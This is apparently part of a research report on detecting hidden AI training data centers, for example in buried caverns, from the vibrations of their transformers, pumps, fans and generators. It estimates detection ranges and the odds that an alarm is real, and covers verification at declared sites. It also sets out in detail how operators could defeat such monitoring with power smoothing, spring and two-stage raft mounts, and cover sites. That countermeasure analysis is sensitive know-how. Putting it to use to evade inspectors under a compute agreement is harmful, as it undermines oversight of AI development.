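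*When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) reports two months of electrical current measurements at a 100 MW training site. The spectrum changed abruptly every few days or weeks, and lines at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz disappeared on July 22, 2025. One three-hour window contained five bursts of faster variation, up to 7 Hz. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) mentions fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz within the high-power phase.

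These measurements are electrical, and whether a machine vibrates in the same rhythm depends on the machine. The estimates below are this report's own and assume a 10 MW site whose load swings 3 MW above and below its average at 0.4 Hz.

**Transformers** vibrate differently as soon as the current changes. The core's vibration depends on the voltage and hardly changes, but the force on the windings grows with the square of the current. If the current swings by 30% at 0.4 Hz, sidebands appear 0.4 Hz above and below the main hum, each about 29% as strong as the part of the hum that comes from the windings. If the windings contribute half the hum, each sideband has about 15% of the hum's strength, and detecting it takes about 45 times as much recording time as detecting the hum. The hum itself is hard to detect because hard rock absorbs 11 dB per kilometer at 120 Hz. A substation outside the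 mountain would carry the same current, and an inspector could measure the swings there far more easily.

Load swings would have little electrical effect on **pumps and fans connected to the grid**. If the load moves the site's voltage by 1% either way, the speed of a four-pole motor changes by about 0.01 Hz, and the sidebands of its tone are about one-eightieth as strong as the tone itself.

**Pumps and fans that follow temperature** have to wait for the heat. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models a liquid-cooled rack as a single thermal mass:

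C dT/dt = Q − (T − T_a)/R − γ m (T − T_in).

C is the rack's heat capacity and Q is the heat from its chips. The term with R is the loss to room air at temperature T_a, and the last term is the heat carried away by coolant that enters at T_in and flows at rate m. Ignoring the loss to the air, a 100 kW rack that stores 250 kJ per °C and whose coolant removes 10 kW per °C responds to a change in heat over about 25 seconds. A slow 30 kW rise would warm the rack by 3 °C, but a 30 kW swing at 0.4 Hz would change its temperature by only 0.05 °C, which a cooling controller would probably ignore.

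Slower changes in power do reach the cooling system. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes power dropping steeply while a cluster saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model that protects against failures) and recovering tens of seconds later. A 30-second drop would take the example rack about 70% of the way to its new temperature, and variable-speed pumps might well slow down. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) reports a training run whose power was steady except for these drops, so they may be a more general sign of training than the fast swings. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) models the power of a cooling source as proportional to the heat load, which suggests that chillers would also respond when a job starts or ends. However, a pump that slows at regular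 intervals would not prove that a facility is running AI, because many industrial processes run in cycles.

**A private power plant** could stamp the rhythm on every motor it feeds. A generator's speed swings by a fraction

Δf/f = ΔP / (4π f_m E),

where ΔP is the swing in load, f_m its frequency and E the energy stored in the spinning machinery. A 15 MW plant that stores three seconds' worth of its output has an E of 45 MJ, so its speed would swing by 1.3%. The tone of a 30 Hz motor would then wobble by 0.4 Hz to either side, with sidebands more than half as strong as the tone itself. The engine's speed control and the motor's inertia would reduce this. It is still the most promising case for a vibration signature of AI training, and it concerns the kind of site that grid records cannot reveal.

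Unfortunately for an inspector, the owner of such a plant has good reason to remove the swings. Choukse and colleagues warn that they can make a turbine's shaft twist at its natural frequency until the metal fatigues. Several remedies already exist:

- *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives idle chips meaningless calculations. It removed the training pulses entirely and slowed the work by less than 3%.
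- Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, filter the swings with energy storage in each rack, without changing the training software.
- NVIDIA builds smoothing into its GB300 racks. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* objects that such hardware wears out in one to two years, and describes a software method instead.

Utilities are also pushing sites to smooth their loads. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, an American utility, limits a site's power swings to 10 MW at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 Hz, and to 2.5 MW from 5 to 55 Hz. A small hidden site drawing 10 MW would meet the lower-frequency limit without smoothing its load.

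The absence of power swings does not rule out an AI data center. The site may smooth its power, or it may run finished models instead of training new ones, which Uptime Institute says does not produce similar patterns. The presence of swings would be better evidence, but specialists have misread them even with direct electrical measurements. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the 0.4 Hz cycle first looked like a problem with the grid's stability. At a data center that did no AI training, faulty backup power units made the load oscillate at more than 14 Hz for two hours.

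### A 95% accurate classifier

Suppose, optimistically, that software can recognize 95% of buried data centers by their vibration and correctly rule out 95% of all other sites. The region it searches has 400 industrial sources of tones and one buried data center, and sensors can detect all of them.

The software would flag 20 of the 400 innocent sites (5%) and would probably flag the hidden one. About one in 21 alarms would be real, so any given alarm would have a 4.5% chance of being right. To raise that chance to 50%, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.24% of innocent sites, or one in 420.

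Running the software again does not help much because its errors are not independent, and a waterworks that resembles a data center this week will still resemble one next week. More sensitive sensors would make the problem worse, since doubling their range quadruples the area they cover and brings in more unrelated machines. *Advanced Array Processing* (2007) describes the same effect in nuclear test monitoring, where searching for ever smaller explosions picks up many signals from human activity. A 5% error rate on the 1.5 million detections in Marcillo and MacCarthy's American tonal noise map would mean about 75,000 false alarms a year, though many would come from the same machines.

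Other information helps far more. An alarm from this software multiplies the odds that a site is a data center by 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the resulting odds depend on the odds before the alarm.

| Situation | Chance before the alarm | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 401 sources | 0.25% | 4.5% |
| One of 21 left after analysts explain 380 from maps and permits | 4.8% | 49% |
| A mountain that other evidence already makes one-third likely | 33% | 90% |

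Crossing known sites off the list is risky because an operator could hide a data center under a real waterworks. The 95% figure is also optimistic. Software at Oak Ridge did slightly better at detecting whether a reactor was on or off, but it was trained on labeled recordings of that same reactor, and nobody has such recordings of hidden data centers.

### Suspected and declared sites

The last row of the table best addresses the base-rate problem. An inspector who already has a reason to suspect one mountain, such as a delivery of transformers or a defector's account, can check whether the tones fit the owner's explanation without having to distinguish the site from every factory in the region. Drainage pumps may still be running in a mine that the owner says is closed, but a cluster of twenty similar motors would be hard to explain. The tones could justify a request for an inspection, even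 though they could not show what is inside.

Monitoring a declared site is easier still because its location and purpose are known, and a switching test like the one at Oak Ridge can match each line to a machine. If an agreement requires the site to shut down, continued pump and chiller tones would be a reason to ask questions. If the agreement allows the site to keep running at its present size, inspectors could compare the operator's maintenance log with the lines that appear and disappear. A new group of lines that the log does not explain might mean that the operator has added cooling.

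A detected tone would not reveal every violation. An operator could replace old chips with new ones that do several times as much computing for the same heat, and the pumps would sound the same.

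## Vibration isolation as a countermeasure

The detection times given earlier assume a motor bolted directly to rock. In an ordinary building, a motor of that size usually stands on steel springs or rubber so that its hum doesn't disturb people upstairs. A monitor therefore needs to know how much of the signal passes through such mounts.

### A machine on springs

A machine on springs bounces at a natural frequency f₀, which depends on its mass m and the springs' total stiffness k:

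f₀ = (1/2π) √(k/m).

Engineers often use the static deflection δ instead, which is how far the springs compress under the machine's weight. The natural frequency is then f₀ = (1/2π) √(g/δ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so a deflection of one inch (25 mm) gives about 3.1 Hz.

When a rotor's imbalance pushes on the machine much faster than f₀, the machine's inertia resists most of the push and the springs hardly compress. The floor feels only the force from that small compression. Transmissibility, the share of the vibrating force that reaches the floor, is

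T = 1 / ((f/f₀)² − 1)

for a tone at frequency f above f₀ and springs without friction. T falls below 1 only when f exceeds √2 f₀. At lower frequencies the springs make matters worse, and near f₀ the machine may bounce violently.

For a 30 Hz tone and 3 Hz springs, T is 1/99, or about 1%. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers analyzes nearly the same case, an 1,800 rpm pump on springs with a one-inch deflection, and rates the isolation "fair" to "high". The Corps distrusts exact percentages because the formula assumes a perfectly rigid floor. A concrete floor in a building may sag by 6 to 13 mm under load, and even under a slab on the ground, the earth acts as another spring. The Corps' manual allows direct use of the formula only on a large expanse of bedrock.

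That exception applies to many caverns. In the running example, the hard rock under a pad 2 m across is roughly 200,000 times stiffer than the springs, so mounts should work better there than in an office block, unless the machines stand on a slab over crushed stone.

### The example motor on 3 Hz springs

If the isolators transmit 1% of the force, the force on the floor drops from 240 N to 2.4 N, and the ground 1 km away moves at about 0.002 nm/s. The recording time needed to detect a perfectly steady tone grows by a factor of about 10,000. If the motor's speed wanders and the analyst has to average 100-second pieces, the factor is about 100 million once many pieces are needed.

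| Noise | 1 km, steady tone | 1 km, wandering tone | 200 m, wandering tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian bedrock at 30 Hz, excellent sensor | 1.7 hours | 18 hours | 2 to 3 minutes |
| JASON's quiet site, excellent sensor | 12 hours | 32 days | 27 minutes |
| Geophone self-noise | 16 months | 90,000 years | 52 years |
| JASON's noisy site | 13 years | 9 million years | 5,000 years |

A single geophone at 1 km had a fair chance of detecting the unisolated motor overnight, but it has no chance of detecting the isolated one. An excellent sensor in quiet rock still could, especially at 200 m. An array of a hundred excellent sensors at JASON's quiet site would shorten the 32 days to about 5 minutes if their noise were independent, or to about 9 hours if the noise at any two had a correlation of 0.1.

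### Slow fans

The same springs do little for a slow machine. Their natural frequency is 3 Hz, so they transmit 56% of the force from a fan that turns 5 times a second. For an 8 m cooling-tower fan turning twice a second, which is below that frequency, they would increase the transmitted force by 80%.

The usual way to reduce transmitted vibration is to use softer springs. For fans below 300 rpm, ASHRAE recommends a natural frequency no higher than 40% of the fan's speed. For a 275 rpm fan, this requires springs that compress by about 3 inches (76 mm), and 19% of the force still passes through them.

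A 500 kg fan rotor turning at 5 Hz with balance grade G6.3 exerts about 99 N, of which the 3 Hz springs would transmit 56 N. At 1 km, the fan would move the ground five times as fast as the isolated motor. It would not be easier to detect, because the noise on Norwegian bedrock is already five times higher at 10 Hz than at 30 Hz.

### Damping and starts

Real mounts have some friction, or damping, which limits the bouncing near f₀ but lets more force through at higher frequencies. If a simple spring and damper have a tenth of the damping that is just enough to stop the machine from bouncing, they amplify the force about fivefold at resonance, whereas an undamped spring would amplify it without limit. However, they pass 2.3% of a 30 Hz force, compared with 1% without damping.

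The machine passes through resonance every time it starts or stops. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers considers this harmless for most machines, which pass through quickly, but a special problem for heavy ones that gain or lose speed slowly. In the running example, this would help a listener little. The rotor's imbalance force at 3 Hz is only 2.4 N, so a fivefold increase gives 12 N for a few seconds at most, which at that low frequency moves the ground less than the steady tone does.

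### What building engineers install

ASHRAE recommends mounts for almost every machine in a cooling plant. The first three columns below come from its handbook, and the last two follow from the formulas above.

| Machine | Recommended mount | Minimum deflection | Natural frequency | Share of a 30 Hz force passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal chiller or cooling tower, ground slab | Rubber or glass-fiber pads | 6 mm | 6.3 Hz | 4.6% |
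| Large pump, ground slab | Springs under a concrete base | 19 mm | 3.6 Hz | 1.5% |
| Engine-driven generator, ground slab | Springs | 19 mm | 3.6 Hz | 1.5% |
| Screw chiller, ground slab | Springs | 25 mm | 3.1 Hz | 1.1% |
| Large pump, upper floor with a long span | Springs under a concrete base | 89 mm | 1.7 Hz | 0.3% |

The figure for pads is the least reliable because rubber's deflection under a steady load poorly predicts how well it isolates vibration.

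Building owners require such mounts in their contracts. The University of Houston's *Vibration Isolation* (2023) requires contractors to provide them for all equipment, pipes and ducts wherever vibration could otherwise reach the structure. A chapter of US federal building criteria, also titled *Vibration Isolation*, requires heavy concrete bases under centrifugal chillers and all pumps. Using an unisolated motor as the reference therefore overestimates the signal from a typical commercial plant, perhaps by a factor of 20 to 100.

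A hidden site may not have typical vibration isolation, because these rules exist for the comfort of people nearby, and a cavern with a small staff has few people to disturb. ASHRAE already calls for much less isolation for machinery on ground slabs than on upper floors.

ASHRAE's vibration limits are also far looser than avoiding detection would require. The limit for homes at night is about 140,000 nm/s, and the strictest, for the most delicate laser and microchip equipment, is about 3,200 nm/s. Even at 50 m, the unisolated example motor stays far below all of these limits, so a plant could meet every limit in the handbook and still be detectable at 1 km.

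### Isolation measured in a London basement

The BBC tested the simple formula in the 1980s because it wanted quiet studios above underground railway lines. *Some Practical Aspects of Vibration Isolation* (Mathers and Walker, 1985) describes tests of an 11-tonne concrete slab, roughly 6 m long, on many types of mount with natural frequencies from 2 to 14 Hz. Passing trains supplied the vibration, so it travelled from the floor to the slab rather than from a machine to the floor, but in the simple model the transmissibility is the same in both directions.

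Below about 30 Hz, the slab behaved much as the model predicts, apart from two sharp losses of isolation, probably caused by the slab's bending resonances at 13.5 and 29.5 Hz. The second is almost exactly the rotation rate of a four-pole motor on a 60 Hz grid. A concrete base under a pump is usually smaller and stiffer than this slab, so its resonances should be higher.

Mathers and Walker found that the isolation stopped improving above 30 Hz, whichever mounts they used. They suspected that airborne sound was carrying vibration around the mounts. To check, they played sound through loudspeakers when no train was passing, measured how much it shook the slab, and scaled the result to the sound level of a train. Airborne sound accounted for nearly all the remaining vibration. They concluded that a simple structure cannot reliably achieve more than about 25 dB of isolation, at which 5.6% of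 the vibration amplitude still gets through.

If the same limit applied to the example motor, the force on the floor would be 13 N instead of 2.4 N. At JASON's quiet site, an excellent sensor 1 km away would need 49 minutes to detect a wandering tone, rather than 32 days. The BBC figure would not apply exactly, because it depends on the train noise and the air space around the slab. But sound is a concern in a cavern. By the earlier estimate, the low-frequency sound of a screw chiller could exert about 13 N on a large wall, several times the force that good springs would transmit, though only part of that sound is in a steady tone.

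Coil springs have their own resonances, which Mathers and Walker measured with a 50 kg stack of steel plates. A rubber mount in the same test followed the simple model closely. ASHRAE warns that no standard test exists for how mounts perform at high frequencies, which is a problem for machines such as screw chillers. High-frequency performance matters less to a distant listener because hard rock absorbs about 27 dB per kilometer at 300 Hz.

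Mounts can also amplify vibration. One BBC control room had two or three times as many mounts as the manufacturer advised, which made the support too stiff, and it resonated at 25 Hz with nearby water pumps. Vibration was 17 dB stronger in the control room than in the pump room, enough to make some staff sick.

### Pipes, ducts and water at Virgo

The best measurements on cooling machinery come from the Virgo detector, whose staff want as little vibration as possible and can switch off any machine to see what changes. *Reducing the Virgo site infrastructure noise* (Fiori, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) reports a campaign between 2020 and 2023 in the halls at the ends of the detector's two arms, where heating, ventilation and air-conditioning machinery dominated floor vibration between 10 and 100 Hz.

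The main fan and its motor already stood on soft springs. The team added damped springs with a cutoff near 3 Hz under the whole housing but noticed no difference in the hall, because other paths were carrying the vibration. When they freed a duct that touched a partition wall, the wall vibrated less but the hall was no quieter. Wrapping the ducts and housing in heavy damping material also helped only locally.

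With the ducts disconnected from the fan housing, covering the openings with plastic foil did not make the hall much quieter, but then covering them with wooden boards did, so most of the sound was traveling through the air inside the ducts. Replacing the fan with one whose blades curve backward reduced the sound by 10 to 20 dB below 50 Hz. The new fan also halved the floor's vibration between 7 and 70 Hz, probably because sound in the hall had been shaking a light scaffold that stood on the floor.

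Isolation worked better on the water system. The team put boilers and pumps on damped springs, fitted rubber joints between pumps and pipes, and separated pipes from the walls. This removed a 47 Hz tone from a boiler fan and clearly reduced the floor's vibration, but a 47.9 Hz line from the pump motors apparently still stood out in the hall.

Water carried some of the remaining vibration. Slowing one pump by 10% weakened the pressure fluctuations in its pipe and the floor's vibration between 30 and 40 Hz. Closing the valve on an unused pipe reduced vibration between 65 and 80 Hz. Worn parts also added vibration, since maintenance cut the vibration at a pump's rotation rate by up to a factor of three.

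A rough calculation shows how easily vibration can bypass a good mount by travelling through the water. The 10 MW site described earlier needs 0.24 cubic meters of water per second, which requires a pipe with a cross-section of about 0.08 m². A pressure fluctuation of 30 pascals, one ten-thousandth of the pump's 3 bar, would push on a bend in that pipe with roughly 2.4 N, as much force as the example motor's springs transmit.

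ASHRAE describes several other ways that pipes can carry vibration past the mounts. Flexible connectors need restraints to keep water pressure from stretching them, and the restraints sometimes cancel most of the isolation the connectors provide. Long pipes also need rigid anchors. A site cooled by a fjord has large pipes running through rock, so vibration may enter the ground more easily through the anchors than through the pump room floor.

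These results show that a monitor cannot calculate the remaining signal from the springs alone. They do not directly give a detection range, because the Virgo sensors were in the building that the machines served, where sound and ducts matter more than they would 1 km away.

### Two-stage mounts on ships

Navies have worked on this problem for decades because hydrophones can pick up a ship's machinery. A common solution is a two-stage mount. The machine stands on springs on a heavy frame, called a raft, which stands on a second set of springs. Well above the system's resonances, the transmissibility is approximately

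T ≈ (f₁ f₂ / f²)²,

where f₁ is the natural frequency of the machine on the upper springs alone and f₂ that of the raft on the lower springs alone. Doubling the frequency of the tone cuts the transmitted force by a factor of 16, compared with 4 for a single stage.

Suppose the example motor stands on 3 Hz springs on a raft half its weight, and the raft stands on a second set of springs that compress as far as the first. About 0.03% of the 30 Hz force, or 0.08 N, reaches the floor. Even at Norwegian noise levels, detecting a perfectly steady tone at 1 km would take ten weeks. But the second stage adds a resonance near 7 Hz and hardly helps with slow machines, so the 5 Hz fan would still transmit half its force.

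ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2017) treats single-stage and two-stage mounts as common measures on ships. According to Covert Shores' *Raft Mountings in submarines*, Sweden was mounting almost the entire inside of its submarines on rafts by the 1970s.

*Development of Diesel Generator Isolation Systems for Low Noise and Vibration*, by Clunis and Bradley, describes how much work a two-stage mount takes. Canada's defense department wanted four 35 m vessels for underwater noise research, each with two 60 kW diesel generators quiet enough to run during measurements. The supplier first offered a baseplate that had worked well when bolted to concrete, but it vibrated so severely on springs that the engineers had to discard it.

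The final design had six mounts above the raft and ten below, with an enclosure around the generator. Every fuel line, cooling hose, exhaust pipe, air duct and electrical cable needed a flexible connection. The engineers compared the stiffness of the hoses and the mounts to make sure the hoses would not undo the isolation. Wu's *Research on the Vibration Isolation Effect Based on the Impedance Relation* also treats flexible joints and pipes as part of the isolation system.

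Hydrophones near the first Canadian vessel confirmed that its underwater noise was satisfactory. This shows that such a system can meet a demanding specification, but Clunis and Bradley do not state the reduction in decibels, so it is unclear whether the system reached the theoretical 0.03%. The project also used specialist designers and repeated tests to isolate two small generators per ship, whereas a large cooling plant may have a hundred machines.

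### Cost, and one bad mount in a hundred

Isolation is cheap compared with the plant. At a generous $10,000 per machine for springs, bases and flexible connections, isolating a hundred machines would cost $1 million. A 10 MW data center costs about $100 million to build, excluding chips, by the common rule of thumb of $10 million per megawatt. The Virgo team used standard parts and made each change within a few hours or working days. It left some ducts and pipes attached to the walls because freeing them would have been too disruptive, so isolation is easier to include in a new plant than to add later.

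Making every mount work is the harder part. According to ASHRAE, most vibration problems in buildings come from badly chosen or installed mounts and from rigid connections around them. Installers sometimes forget to remove the shipping blocks. Confirming by measurement on site that mounts perform as designed is also very difficult.

One such fault can dominate a whole site. A hundred copies of the example motor, all on good 3 Hz springs and with random phases, would together exert about 24 N on the rock. If one of them stood on a forgotten block, it would exert up to 240 N, ten times as much as the other ninety-nine together. A rigid pipe carrying a tenth of one motor's force would transmit as much as all hundred mounts combined. In both cases the force would appear as a single narrow spectral line, the easiest signal for an analyst to find.

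A monitor might therefore reasonably plan for the strongest tone from machines of this size to have a force between 2.4 and 240 N, or more if a rotor is worn. If no signal is detected, the machines could be well isolated, or the hill could just as easily be empty. Similarly, nobody can tell why the indoor pumps at Oak Ridge produced no detectable signal.
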